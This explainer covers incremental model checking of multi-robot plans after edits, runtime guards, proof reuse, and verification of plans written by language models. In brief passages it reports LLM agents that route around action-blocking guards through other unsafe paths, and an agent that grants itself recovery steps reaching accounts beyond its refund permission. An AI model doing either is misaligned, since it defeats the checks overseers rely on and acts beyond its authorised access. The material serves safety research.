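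An addition that needs checking can still be safe and useful. In the original aisle plans, a robot that has queued can't leave the queue. Giving robot B a move from WAITING back to OUTSIDE would let it leave. Mutual exclusion would still hold, because the new move only takes B away from the aisle and the rules for entering the aisle are unchanged.

The response property does not survive. In the original plans a WAITING B eventually gets INSIDE, provided we assume strong fairness. With the new move, the team can repeat these four states forever:

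(OUTSIDE, OUTSIDE) → (WAITING, WAITING) → (INSIDE, WAITING) → (INSIDE, OUTSIDE) → (OUTSIDE, OUTSIDE).

B queues when A does, leaves the queue while A is in the aisle, and queues again when A next does. Whenever B is WAITING, A is WAITING or INSIDE, so B never has permission to enter and the fairness assumption doesn't help. Before the edit, B had to stay in the queue, and eventually A would be OUTSIDE while B was still WAITING. A designer who checked only mutual exclusion would approve the new move without noticing that it can keep B out of the aisle forever.

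### When each robot has its own plan

The table has one column for invariants in a single plan and another for invariants in separate plans, because some guarantees no longer hold when each robot edits its own plan. A joint move is possible only if both robots' plans allow it.

Narrowing B's condition can only narrow the condition for the joint move. Deleting or specialising a move in one robot's plan therefore deletes or specialises moves in the joint plan, so the guarantee carries over. Gordon points out that the team then doesn't need to form the joint plan, however many agents are learning independently.

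Widening B's condition can change the condition for a joint move from "never" to something possible, which adds a move to the joint plan. B's own plan always contained a move from WAITING to INSIDE, but the joint plan had no move from (WAITING, WAITING) to (INSIDE, INSIDE) until the manager widened the aisle rule, so generalising B's plan also extended the team's plan.

Shifting a condition to an existing move loses its guarantee for a related reason. In a single plan, the edit preserves invariants because the agent could already reach the state it now goes to. In a team, the other agents' states also matter. A and B could each reach INSIDE under the original plans, but never at the same time, and the edit can let them be there together.

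Gordon's planetary team, which has a far rover (F), a carrier (I) and a lander (L), is a less obvious case. The invariant is that I never delivers while L is transmitting. In the old plan, when L transmits while I is receiving, L goes to its RECEIVING state. Suppose someone wants L to transmit for longer and edits the plan so that L stays in TRANSMITTING instead. The table shows one step of the mission before and after the edit.

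| | F | I | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at the start | COLLECTING | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |
| Action taken | deliver | receive | transmit |
| Next state, old plan | DELIVERING | DELIVERING | RECEIVING |
| Next state, edited plan | DELIVERING | DELIVERING | TRANSMITTING |

The team has reached a joint state that this step used to avoid, with rover I in DELIVERING and rover L in TRANSMITTING. Rover I can only deliver from there, while L may transmit. If L transmits, the team breaks the invariant on the next step, although nobody edited either rover. Nothing new has become reachable in L's own plan, because L could already be in TRANSMITTING and transmit there.

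L's old plan allowed transmitting during a delivery, and its rule for that case was to stay in TRANSMITTING. The invariant held because L moved on to receiving in the same step that sent I off to deliver. This depended on the timing of both plans, so nobody could have found it by reading either one alone.

As far as these theorems go, a robot can do less without a new check of the whole team. If L's transmitter breaks, for example, L can delete the transmit action on its own. But if a robot is to do more, or to do the same things in different circumstances, someone has to check the whole team's plans again.

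Two robots that edit their plans at the same time can also invalidate each other's safety checks. Gordon avoids this by assuming that the agents take turns making one change at a time. For example, in one version of the aisle, the robots deadlock because both follow B's entry rule. A can fix this by widening its rule to "B is not INSIDE", which gives the original, safe plans. By symmetry, B can safely make the equivalent change instead. But if both robots widen their rules at once, and each checks its change against the other's old plan, both edits pass and the robots can collide.

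*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) states a requirement for software agents that would prevent this. The agents it covers give themselves new subgoals during long tasks, after an observation, a failure or a handover to another agent. No change to the plan, and no action with an effect, may go ahead "without a current proof". B's proof was valid when B made it but stopped being current when A changed its rule. The paper also has a software counterpart of the wider aisle rule. An administrative agent has permission to issue refunds on one customer's account, but when something goes wrong, it writes itself recovery steps that extend to other accounts.

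### Is deletion always safe?

The aisle example is an exception to the apparently absolute guarantee for deletion. Giving A the same entry rule as B narrows A's condition, so the edit is a specialisation, but it turns the original plans into the version that deadlocks. Mutual exclusion still holds, as the theorem guarantees, but the plans now fail both tests of progress. It is no longer always possible for the team to get a robot INSIDE, and a WAITING B may never get INSIDE, even under strong fairness.

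The theorem covers neither test, because Gordon considers only properties that each run has or lacks by itself. Whether "the team can still get a robot INSIDE" is true depends on which runs remain possible, so removing runs can make it false.

An edit can also turn an unfair run into a fair one. The original plans allowed a run in which both robots stay at the entrance forever, because a robot may always stay put. The test ignored that run as unfair, since A could have gone in at any step. The edit removes that chance, so the same run now counts as fair, and B waits forever in it. Because deletion can enlarge the set of fair runs even as it shrinks the set of all runs, a response property that depends on fairness needs a new check after any edit.

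A plan with dead ends is worse, because Gordon's definitions count only infinite runs. Suppose B's plan makes it leave the aisle one step after it enters. The plan then has the response property that whenever B is INSIDE, it is eventually OUTSIDE. If the move out of the aisle is deleted, B can still enter, but once INSIDE it has no moves, not even staying put. B never enters in any of the remaining infinite runs, so the response property holds because its trigger never occurs. The theorem is formally correct, but in the warehouse B drives into the aisle and stays there.

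Gordon warns that the agent must check that it hasn't produced a useless plan, defined as one with no runs, but leaves the method for future work. B's plan would pass this check, since B can stay OUTSIDE forever. Gordon also assumes that the learner keeps every plan complete, with a move for whatever the other agents do, which would rule out the dead end. But deleting or narrowing a move can break this assumption and leave a robot with nothing to do, even though these edits have the strongest guarantee. Shifting a condition from one move to another leaves no gap in the plan.

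The lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Katoen, 2019) state the theorem only for systems without terminal states, meaning states with no way out. They also give a version for safety properties, which include invariants, that compares finite runs. For invariants, there is also a direct argument. Deletion can't make a new joint state reachable, so if (INSIDE, INSIDE) was unreachable before, it still is, even if a robot gets stuck.

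This is true of the model, but it may not be true of the robots. The joint plan needs a move from every robot at every step, so if one robot is stuck, the whole model stops, whereas the other real robots would keep moving. Suppose A's plan relies on B leaving on time. Once A sees B go in, A waits one step and then enters without looking again. This is safe with B's original exit. If that exit is deleted, B gets stuck and the search stops without finding a collision, but in the warehouse A would still enter after one step and drive into B.

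Baier and Katoen describe a remedy in which every state without a way out gets a move to a special stop state, whose only move is back to itself. For the aisle, the designer would have to add the stop state to B's own plan, since adding it to the joint plan would make A stop too, and would have to count it as inside the aisle. The search can then continue with B parked and A moving, and it finds the collision. But the remedy adds a move, so this edit is no longer a pure deletion, and the guarantee that made the check unnecessary no longer applies.

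A simpler precaution is to make sure every robot always has at least one permitted move, whatever the others do. The aisle plans do this with the rule that a robot may always stay put. As long as nobody deletes that rule, deleting other moves can't stop the model early, but it can still leave both robots waiting at the entrance.

### Why not just block the forbidden move?

This checking may seem unnecessary if a small guard program can block, at the last moment, any command that would put a second robot in the aisle. People could then edit the plans as they liked, and the invariant would still hold.

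Gordon replies in a footnote that a run-time check of this kind is possible, but there would be no assurance that the plan still achieves the agent's goals without the blocked action. Gordon also generally advises against removing the forbidden action from the agent's repertoire, because the situation or the rules may change and the agent may need the action later.

The aisle with the wider rule illustrates the footnote. Both robots are WAITING and both ask to enter. If the guard refuses both, it will face the same two requests at the next step, and if it keeps refusing, neither robot ever gets in. If it always favours A, it restores the original plan, and B loses the freedom the manager wanted to give it. Alternating between them would work well, but the guard would then be making a decision that the plans left open. That makes the guard part of the plan, so somebody should check it.

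The guard must also check both requests before either robot moves. If B has its own guard that checks only whether A is INSIDE, that guard will let B go while A is WAITING.

In the planetary example, the guard would act when rover I is about to deliver and L is about to transmit. It could make L pause instead of transmitting, which L's plan allows. The invariant then holds, but the rover has delivered its samples to a lander that is not receiving, and its plan sends it back to collect more. Whether the samples are lost depends on details that the plans leave out. Blocking L's transmission also leaves the edit that led to this situation uncorrected.

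In terms of the theorems, a guard deletes joint moves while the team is running. This preserves any invariant the plans already obey and can enforce others, but it can also leave the robots stuck, for the same reasons as any other deletion.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) examines what enforcement systems do when a language-model agent's plan violates a safety property. All but one of the systems it covers block the action, log the problem and continue, or abort the task. The exception, Agent-C, replaces the single offending call with one that complies. None of them generates a new sequence of steps that obeys all the rules and still reaches the goal.

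This may be acceptable for some software agents. An agent that can't issue a refund can stop and ask a person while the customer waits. But a robot that stops in the middle of an aisle is in everyone's way, and a rover on another planet may not be able to get an answer from a person in time.

Gordon later became more sympathetic to guards. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Gordon reports having leaned over the years towards checking at run time, because formal methods took so much computation that, in Gordon's experience, they had always been hard to scale up to complex real-world problems. Gordon suggests a design in which a simple controller does the routine work while a monitor above it provides strict guarantees where they are needed. Since this objection is only to slow checks, the point in Gordon's footnote still stands that a guard can enforce the rule without showing that the robots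 will still get their work done.

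## How can the re-check be fast enough to run during a mission?

After an edit, a full check rebuilds the joint plan and searches it from the start, even if the edit widened only one condition in one robot's plan. In Gordon's scheme, a re-check follows every edit that could break a rule, and the agents have to wait mid-task for the result. Incremental re-verification shortens the wait by keeping the results of the last check and examining only what the edit could have affected.

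### Restarting the search where the plan changed

Gordon's algorithm keeps the joint plan and a record of the joint states that the last search visited. The joint plan is a table with a row for each joint state and a column for each joint action (one action per agent). Each entry gives the next joint state, or zero if there is no such move. When an agent edits its own plan, the re-check has three steps:

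1. Update the table. Only rows that contain the edited state can change, and only in the column for the affected joint action.
2. Choose the starting points, which are the joint states in those rows that the last search visited.
3. Search from each starting point, taking only the changed move at first. If the move breaks the invariant, report a violation. If it leads to a state on the record, stop there. If it leads anywhere else, continue as an ordinary depth-first search.

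The manager's wider rule for the aisle lets B enter while A is WAITING. Both robots are WAITING only in the joint state WW, so only WW gains moves. It used to lead to itself and to IW, and now it also leads to WI and II. The last search visited WW, so the re-check starts there. WI is already on the record and needs no further work. II is not on the record, and both robots are INSIDE, so the re-check fails after looking at two of the 28 moves in the edited joint plan.

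To print a complete counterexample, the checker also needs the path the team took to WW. If it saved the path that the depth-first search took, it prints OO, OW, OI, WO, WW, II. This run is correct but has six states, while the shortest one, OO, WW, II, has three.

The new move that lets B leave the queue is an edit that passes the re-check. It adds six joint moves, two each from OW, WW and IW, and all six lead to states already in the record. The re-check therefore confirms mutual exclusion with six lookups and no searching.

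The re-check can safely stop at a recorded state because the last search already explored everything reachable from it by the old moves. A run that later uses a changed move must do so from one of the starting points, which the re-check covers separately. Gordon concludes that the algorithm is sound and complete for invariants and finds every new violation.

Response properties need more work because they depend on the order of events. The queue-leaving edit leads only to old states, but it lets B queue repeatedly without ever getting in. Gordon's version for response properties therefore clears the whole record and searches again through everything that can follow the changed move. Gordon claims soundness for rules that concern later events or have no time direction, but not for rules that depend on earlier events, such as "B must not go in until A has been in once". A search that restarts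 in the middle of a run has no information about earlier events unless the joint state stores it.

The record can also go out of date. Suppose A loses its move from OUTSIDE to WAITING. Deleting a move needs no check, so the team keeps using the old record, which still lists WW. If B's rule is widened later, the re-check starts at WW, finds II and raises an alarm, although A can no longer queue and the edit is harmless. A record outdated by deletions never makes the re-check miss a violation, because deletions can't make new states reachable. But it does cause false alarms, so a team that often deletes moves should run a full search when it has time to spare.

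### A shorter test for generalised moves

If the whole team works from one joint plan, re-checking a generalised move requires no search. Widening a condition from y to y ∨ z can't make a new state reachable in a single plan, so the only new thing a run can contain is an action in z.

Gordon's shortcut for invariants is sound and complete. It first tests whether the last check visited the state where the move begins. If not, the edit is harmless. Otherwise, the shortcut compares each action in z with the actions that the invariant forbids. The two rovers and the lander have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint actions. The rule that the carrier must not deliver while the lander transmits forbids two of these, one for each of the far rover's two possible actions. If an edit allows one extra joint action, the shortcut needs at most two comparisons, however many states the plan has.

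It is unsound when each agent has its own plan, because generalising one agent's move can add a move to the joint plan, as the wider aisle rule did. Testing B's plan alone would reveal nothing forbidden in that edit, because no agent is in the aisle when B sets off while A is WAITING. Teams with separate plans therefore need the three-step algorithm.

Gordon's second shortcut, for response properties □(p → ◇q), is more cautious. If every action the old condition allowed was a response q, an earlier trigger may have depended on this move for its response, so the new actions must all be responses too. In every case, the new actions must not include a trigger p. An edit that fails either test gets the verdict "avoid".

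Suppose the lander always receives during a certain move, and an edit lets it pause instead. A run could then complete the move without the lander receiving the delivery that the far rover triggered. The shortcut therefore rejects the edit, even if the lander always receives on the next step. The shortcut is sound, but it is incomplete because it doesn't check later steps.

### How much time the incremental methods saved

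Gordon timed the algorithms on teams of three agents with 12 joint actions and either 25 or 45 states per agent. The plans were random, apart from changes that made them obey the rules before the edit. Each algorithm ran 30 times, six for each of five properties, and competing algorithms received the same plans and edits. In the first set of runs, each agent had its own plan, and the edit changed one randomly chosen entry in one agent's table. The table below gives the average times in seconds for agents with 45 states.

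| Task | Full | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants: form or update the joint plan | 0.193 | 0.0006 |
| Invariants: search | 0.212 | 0.0005 |
| Response properties: form or update the joint plan | 0.587 | 0.0018 |
| Response properties: search | 0.183 | 0.091 |

For invariants, the total fell from 0.405 seconds to 0.0011, about 350 times faster. (Gordon prints a total of 0.0018 seconds for the incremental method, but the parts don't add up to that.) The gain was about 150-fold at 25 states, so it grew with the size of the plans. For response properties, the gain shrank from about thirteenfold at 25 states to about eightfold at 45. Almost all of the eightfold gain came from updating the joint plan, since the search itself was only twice as fast.

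Much of the saving in the table update comes from how few entries an edit affects. Three agents with 45 states each have 45³ = 91,125 joint states, and with 12 actions the table has 1,093,500 entries. Changing one entry in one agent's plan affects at most 45² = 2,025 of them.

No violations arose in this first set, so it measured speed and didn't test whether the incremental methods catch errors. The case for their soundness rests on Gordon's argument about what an edit can affect. The random plans probably also favoured the incremental search. They were dense (most states had moves for most actions), so a new move would nearly always lead to a state the last search had already reached. A plan for real work has more structure, and one new move could make many new states reachable.

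In the second set of runs, the team had a single joint plan and the edit generalised one move. At 45 states, the shortcut for invariants took about two millionths of a second and a full search took 0.205 seconds, so the shortcut was roughly 100,000 times faster. The three-step algorithm took about three millionths of a second, so the shortcut hardly improved on it. Some edits in this set did break an invariant, and both methods reported the same number of violations as the full search.

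The paper's headline speedup, a factor of half a billion, is for the response shortcut. At 45 states, the shortcut took six millionths of a second and the full check took 2,871 seconds, or about 48 minutes. The full check was slow mainly because it listed every violation. It found an average of 12,553 per run and started a second search for each one, whereas the shortcut stopped after a single verdict. In the first set of runs, which had no violations to list, a full response check on plans of the same size took 0.77 seconds. The shortcut would be about 130,000 times faster than that.

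Accuracy is a bigger problem. A third of the shortcut's verdicts at 25 states were false alarms, and half were at 45 states. The shortcut rejected the edit in about 22 of the 30 runs at 45 states, so about two in three of those rejections were of safe edits.

Gordon replies that the shortcut is so fast that an agent can try a long series of edits until one passes. This is reasonable if many different edits would do, as in evolutionary search. It's less help to a lander that needs one particular edit because its only working rover is R2. Gordon also suggests running a slower check whenever the shortcut rejects an edit, which suits that case better. The team then gets an immediate answer for edits that pass and a more accurate one for the rest.

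### Why the worst case is no better

Suppose A's plan includes a thousand states for working in a cold store, but the condition for going through the cold-store door is "never", so the last search visited none of those states. If an edit lets A through the door, the re-check starts from that single move but then has to explore every combination of A's thousand states with whatever B may be doing. The old results don't help because they cover only the part of the plan before A goes through the door.

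For n agents with k states each and g joint actions, Gordon's analysis gives these orders of growth:

| Task | Full | Incremental, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Form or update the joint plan | kⁿ · g · n | kⁿ⁻¹ · n |
| Search for invariant violations | kⁿ · g | kⁿ · g |

The update always saves a factor of k · g, which is 540 for the larger plans in the experiment, though the measured saving was a little over 300. The search has no guaranteed saving. Both columns also grow exponentially with the number of agents, so incremental methods only postpone the problem of large teams.

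A good average check time is therefore not enough for a robot with a deadline. The check also needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when time runs out. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) runs its checks in PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour, and counts any check that takes longer than 900 seconds as not verified. Fifteen minutes is a long time for a robot to wait during a mission, but treating an unfinished check as a failure is the right choice for safety.

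### Other ways to reuse a model check

Before Gordon's work, Sokolsky and Smolka presented what they believed to be the first incremental model checker in *Incremental Model Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus* (1994). It takes a set of added and deleted moves as input, so it can process a batch of edits together. Gordon's algorithms take one change at a time, and Gordon left open whether it is better to handle a batch as a series of single edits or to run a full check. According to Gordon, Sokolsky and Smolka's method did well in tests but has the same worst case as a full check, and it was designed for a single system rather than for a team whose members edit separate plans.

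A checker can also work backwards from the edit. *Efficient Synthesis of Network Updates* (2014) describes a checker for changes to computer networks. It labels each state with the formulas that are true there. A label such as "a collision is possible from here" depends on what can happen later, so if one state changes, only its label and those of the states that can lead to it may need to change.

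This works well when a plan mostly runs in one direction. It would help little with the aisle, where the robots move in a loop and each of the eight reachable states is an ancestor of all the others.

Other methods narrow down which runs need checking. *Incorporating Data Dependencies and Properties in Difference Verification with Conditions* (2023) compares the old and new versions of a program and selects the runs in which the change might have introduced a violation, deliberately including too many rather than too few. It then describes these runs with an automaton, which an ordinary verifier uses to explore only those runs. Unlike with Gordon's approach, engineers can keep the verifier they already use.

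*Reusing Precisions for Efficient Regression Verification* (2013) stores only the level of detail that the last proof needed. To show that the aisle is safe, for example, a checker must track where each robot is relative to the aisle, but it can ignore battery charge and cargo. Working out which details matter can take much of the effort, and they often stay the same after an edit, so the next check can start with them and add more only if the proof fails.

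### Keeping the proof instead of the states

The list of visited states is a kind of proof, called an inductive invariant, because it includes the starting state, no move leads out of it, and none of its states breaks the rule. A re-check only has to test whether any new move leads from a state in the list to one outside it.

A formula can do the same job in far less space, without a list of joint states. For the original aisle plans, "at most one robot is INSIDE" is inductive, so after an edit the checker only needs to test whether the new moves preserve it. Letting B leave the queue never adds a robot to the aisle, so that edit passes. The wider rule fails because it lets A and B enter together from WW.

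A failed test is harder to interpret, because the plan may still be safe. In the aisle with a single key, the inductive invariant was that every robot INSIDE holds the key. Suppose an edit lets a robot hang the key on a hook inside the aisle while it works and take it back before leaving. The aisle is as safe as before, since no robot outside can reach that hook, but the old invariant is now false. The checker needs a new invariant stating that at most one robot is INSIDE and that, while it is there, the key is either with it or on the inner hook.

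Some algorithms take advantage of the new invariant's similarity to the old one. IC3, a widely used model-checking algorithm, builds an inductive invariant as a collection of clauses. In *Incremental Formal Verification of Hardware*, Chockler, Ivrii and colleagues adapted it for chip designs that differ only slightly from the previous version. Their algorithm keeps the parts of the old invariant that are still inductive for the new design, then searches for whatever is missing. It can also reuse an old counterexample, which helps when an engineer's attempted fix has failed.

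*Incremental Property Directed Reachability* (Blankestijn and Laarman, 2023) handles both changes that restrict a system and changes that relax it. (Property directed reachability is another name for IC3.) Generalising or extending a plan is a relaxation, and the method aims to reuse clauses from the earlier check in that case too. One experiment checked parallel programs while gradually allowing more interleavings, the ways in which the programs' steps can alternate. The incremental version reused a substantial share of its clauses and was significantly faster than SPACER, an established implementation of IC3.

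A stored proof also lets one machine check another's work. When one agent verifies the joint plan for everybody, as in Gordon's team, the others must trust its verdict. If it also sent them an inductive invariant, each agent could test that invariant against the plan with a much simpler program. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) does this for circuits. It verifies that two versions of a circuit behave identically. IC3's proofs are inductive invariants, so a separate program called Certifaiger can check them. The paper also compares against dprove, a tool that gives verdicts without certificates and whose method may not be able to produce them at present.

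*Some Issues on Incremental Abstraction-Carrying Code* describes a system in which a supplier sends each program with a certificate, which the receiving computer checks before running the program. When the program changes, the supplier sends a certificate for the update. The receiver keeps a record of which results depend on which others, so it can re-check only the affected ones. With robots, a large computer would do the long search, and the robot would only have to run a short check.

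### Gains on realistic edits

The best recent figures on proof reuse come from chip and software design. *Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026) describes a system in which a language-model agent refines a design one step at a time, with a small proof for each step. After an edit, the system keeps every proof whose premises are unchanged. Reuse made checking 2.51 times faster on a prepared chain of five steps, but only 1.25 times faster on edits that an agent had actually made, perhaps because those edits changed more premises.

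These gains are far smaller than Gordon's 350-fold gain, but the two systems do very different work, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Gordon's edits each changed one entry in a random table, so the test with real edits is probably a better guide to the benefit for a working team.

Ding and Shang also avoid some re-checks by proving a whole family of designs correct at once. One of their templates loads blocks of data into shared memory slots ahead of time, and it must never refill a slot that some part of the program is still reading. This is a close relative of mutual exclusion in the aisle. The condition for safety is

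P ≤ S − 2 + β,

where P is how many blocks ahead the program loads, S is the number of slots, and β is 1 if the program waits at an extra barrier after each block and 0 if it doesn't. The checker confirmed that this condition was exact for all 24 combinations they tried, in a small model with two groups of threads. An optimiser can now change P, S or β as often as it likes, and the only check needed is the inequality.

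A robot team could use the same idea for changes that designers can foresee. The aisle plans are safe however long a robot stays INSIDE, so B can carry heavier loads or drive more slowly without a new check.

How a program is written also affects how much a re-check can save. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for re-verifying programs in a subset of C after edits. Programmers can annotate these programs with conditions that must hold at certain points, such as the start and end of a function. In fully annotated programs, the incremental method outperformed a complete re-verification. In programs without annotations, the gains ranged from significant to striking, but they depended on where the edit was, because the verifier works through such a program from beginning to end. The method added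 no overhead when it verified a program from scratch.

Studies with robots give fewer figures for reuse. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) lets a mission planner reuse verified plans after a change if the stage that produced them can guarantee they are still correct. In its experiments, verification and search time rose with the number of tasks but showed no clear trend with the number of robots. The time depended instead on the particular plan the planner produced, so a team would find it hard to predict how long its next check will take.

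### Re-testing revised rules in simulation

Some controllers are too hard to model for any of these proofs, so they are usually tested in simulation instead. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) describes a systematic way to do this for controllers that consist of a finite list of rules. Diagnostic tests detect specific kinds of failure, each with a predefined set of permitted repairs that add a rule, delete a rule or change the rules' priorities. The revised controller then runs in simulations that were not used to choose the repair, with either new random seeds or copies of the same starting states.

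Garrone tried this on a simplified model of a business that manages its stock on a limited budget, and found three outcomes. Some failures came from a lack of resources, and no single rule edit could repair them. Some repairs helped but broke another threshold or guardrail, so the procedure rejected them. In the third case, removing a rule that smoothed orders had made them volatile, and a single edit repaired the fault.

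The third case is consistent with the guarantee that deletions are safe, because that guarantee covers deleting moves and this case deletes a rule. When a controller loses one rule, another may apply in its place and make the controller do something it would not have done before. In Gordon's terms, this shifts a condition from one move to another. A robot team whose plans are lists of rules therefore can't assume it is safe to skip the check after removing a rule.

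Garrone's re-test also covers only the runs the simulator produces, so it could easily miss a rare collision like the one the wider aisle rule allows.

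## How are plans written by language models checked against a team's safety rules?

A plan from a language model can be entirely new, whereas an edited plan usually keeps most of the old plan's moves. The checker may therefore have no earlier result to reuse and have to search the whole plan. Lim and colleagues check a factory's plans this way before any robot moves. People describe the product and the safety rules in ordinary English, and a language model translates both.

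### From a product request to a joint plan

In the smallest of the three test scenarios, two robot arms carry printed parts, including a small gear and a circular pin, to a shared assembly station. GPT-5 takes the request and a list of what each robot can do, and generates a task graph. Each node is a task, such as picking up the gear, and an arrow from one task to another means the first must finish before the second starts.

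A program then compiles the graph into a joint plan. Each task adds two events to the plan, its start and its completion. A task can start once every task with an arrow into it is complete. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, they can happen in either order or overlap.

A missing arrow can therefore be dangerous. Suppose the plan has a pick and a move for each part, with an arrow from each pick to its move but none between the gear's tasks and the pin's. Each part has four events in a fixed order, and the two sequences can interleave in 70 ways. If a safety rule says that the pin must start moving before the gear does, half of these runs break it, even though each part is picked before it is moved.

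The rules go through a separate translation. An operator writes each one in English, and the model sorts it into a form with fields for the type of rule, the process, the product, the robot, the event and the context. The controller turns the form into a formula. With g for the gear's move, p for the pin's move and U for "until", the ordering rule becomes

¬g U p,

or "no g until p". A domain expert confirms that the formula means what the operator meant. From there the check is a depth-first search for a reachable violation, as it was for the aisle. An assembly job comes to an end, so the search also tests each rule at the end of the plan, in case the rule required something that never happened.

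### Sending the counterexample back

When the search finds a violation, the controller sends GPT-5 a structured prompt containing the unsafe plan, the broken rule, the run that broke it, and the available functions, robots and locations. The model must reply with a revised list of tasks, the predecessors of each task, and a reason for each change.

In the gear example, the obvious repair is to add an arrow from the pin's move to the gear's. This leaves 15 of the 70 runs, and all 15 obey the rule. Adding an arrow only removes runs, so by Gordon's theorems it can't break a mutual-exclusion rule that the plan already obeyed. It can stop the work, though, if the arrows form a circle in which every task waits for another. The model may also drop one arrow while adding another, so the controller has to check the revised plan against every rule again.

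A fixed program could also add the arrow. Lim and colleagues accept that this works in common cases, but a violation can have more than one possible repair. If two tasks must not overlap, either could go first, and the better order may depend on which robot is free. The researchers leave this choice to the model and allow at most five repairs per plan. The table gives averages over 20 trials of each scenario.

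| Robots / parts / rules | Rules obeyed, GPT-5 alone | Rules obeyed, with checks and repairs | Repairs | States explored | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 / 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 170 | 0.10 s |
| 3 / 4 / 3 | 75.9% | 91.7% | 2.2 | 1,378 | 1.53 s |
| 4 / 6 / 4 | 50% | 86.3% | 3.9 | 14,618 | 25.46 s |

GPT-5 alone also had the safety rules in its prompt, in English, and still broke between a quarter and a half of them.

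The number of states grew 86-fold from the smallest scenario to the largest, and the checking time grew about 250-fold. The implementation is probably responsible for some of that slowness, since Gordon's program, about 25 years earlier, searched joint plans with about six times as many states in a fraction of a second. But exponential growth would eventually make a faster program too slow as well.

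### Why a plan that still fails must be refused

The table gives the percentage of rules obeyed, but a plan is unsafe if it breaks even one. In the largest scenario, 20 plans were each checked against four rules, for a total of 80 checks. A score of 86.25 per cent means that 69 checks passed and 11 failed. Those 11 violations could be spread over as few as 3 plans or as many as 11, so between 9 and 17 of the 20 plans obeyed every rule.

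Lim and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to repair, because GPT-5 had to interpret the feedback and write a corrected plan. The search that detects violations is sound and complete for the model of the factory, so a pass after the fourth repair is as reliable as a pass on the first draft. The repairs have no such guarantee, and a language model can repeat the same mistake until its attempts run out. Lim and colleagues leave the question of whether the loop converges for future work.

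The controller must therefore refuse a plan that still fails after the last repair, because it already has an example of a run that the plan allows and the rule forbids. That run remains possible even if the plan obeys the other three rules and the model gave a convincing reason for every change. Refusing the plan leaves the parts unassembled until a person or another planner takes over, but using the final draft would let at least three of the 20 largest jobs go ahead with a known violation.

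Refusing a whole plan before work starts also differs from blocking single actions along the way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that use software tools for transactions. Guards blocked 94 per cent of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A search of the whole plan also covers those routes, provided they are in the model.

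### Checking while the model is still writing

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text, including draft plans, before they answer. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks these drafts with a program that pauses the reasoning at words such as "wait" or "alternatively" and has the same model write out the plan so far. VAL, a standard plan validator, then checks the draft. If the draft is valid, the program stops and returns it. If it is safe but unfinished, the reasoning continues. If it contains an error, the program inserts a description of the error into the reasoning. After three identical errors in a row, the program tells the model to reconsider the whole approach.

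On their own, the models often missed their errors, revising fewer than 37 per cent of their unsafe drafts by the next checkpoint. They also lost good plans by continuing to reason. On a set of 100 lift-scheduling problems, the largest model failed 32 times, and in 27 of those cases it had already drafted a valid plan.

The next table shows the percentage of 500 planning problems solved by three open models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

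| Method | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| Feedback on finished plans, up to three rounds | 13.6 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| Feedback on drafts during reasoning | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| Both kinds of feedback | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |

The mid-sized model did better with late checks, which gave feedback on finished plans, than with early ones. Combining the two worked best at every model size, and for the largest model it also cut the average time per problem from 132 seconds to 116.

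Draft extraction is imperfect, and the extracted plan agreed with a human reading of the reasoning at 87.5 per cent of 128 checkpoints. Extraction errors can waste time, but they can't cause the program to return a bad plan, because it returns the same plan that VAL checked. Each check currently starts from scratch. Xu and colleagues suggest incremental verification, since successive drafts may begin with the same actions.

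These problems are quite different from those on a factory floor. "Unsafe" mostly meant that an action was impossible at that point, such as lifting a block with another on top of it. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 500. Classical planners need a complete formal description of the problem, but where one exists, they would be a sensible fallback when a controller rejects a language model's plan.

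### Checking a change before the team adopts it

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, check each proposed change before it enters the team's shared mission record. A language model or any other program may propose to assign a robot, postpone a task or repair part of the plan, but it can't change the record itself. A verifier tests the proposal against task order, the robots' abilities and remaining energy, timing, and reservations of shared workstations. If the proposal passes, the system makes the whole change in one indivisible step. If no proposal passes, the team makes no new commitment for the moment.

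This is proof by induction carried out during the mission, one change at a time. The verifier therefore doesn't have to search every possible future, but it can't detect whether a change leads to a dead end. The design also stops two robots from unsafely widening their aisle rules at once, because the second edit must pass a check against a record that already includes the first.

In a simulated factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks, the full system completed every task in all five runs, with no invalid commitments and no conflicts over workstations. The absence of violations is partly to be expected, because the audit counts breaches of largely the same conditions that the verifier tests. A variant that kept the verifier but used a simpler record averaged 5.0 invalid commitments and 5.4 workstation conflicts per run, so a verifier also needs an accurate record of what each robot has reserved.

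When the verifier was removed in a simulated construction project, also with 12 robots, the team made an average of 26.7 invalid commitments per run. A manager could easily miss this effect because the team's score for completed work, which included penalties for violations, fell only from 92.1 to 90.2 per cent.

Verification took most of the computing time spent on decisions. Over a whole mission it took about one second with 6 robots, 16 seconds with 12 and 150 seconds with 20, though the larger teams also had more tasks. Tang and colleagues limit their guarantee to the conditions in the record, and assume that the record is never more optimistic than the actual conditions. If the record shows more battery than a robot has, the verifier may approve a trip that the robot can't finish.

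### Checking timed motion

A task such as "move the gear" does not specify the robot's path or speed. *T³ Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) checks these too, for a single robot. A language model lists the places to visit, then assigns each a time, then writes a program to drive the robot. The output of each stage is checked, and work that fails is sent back.

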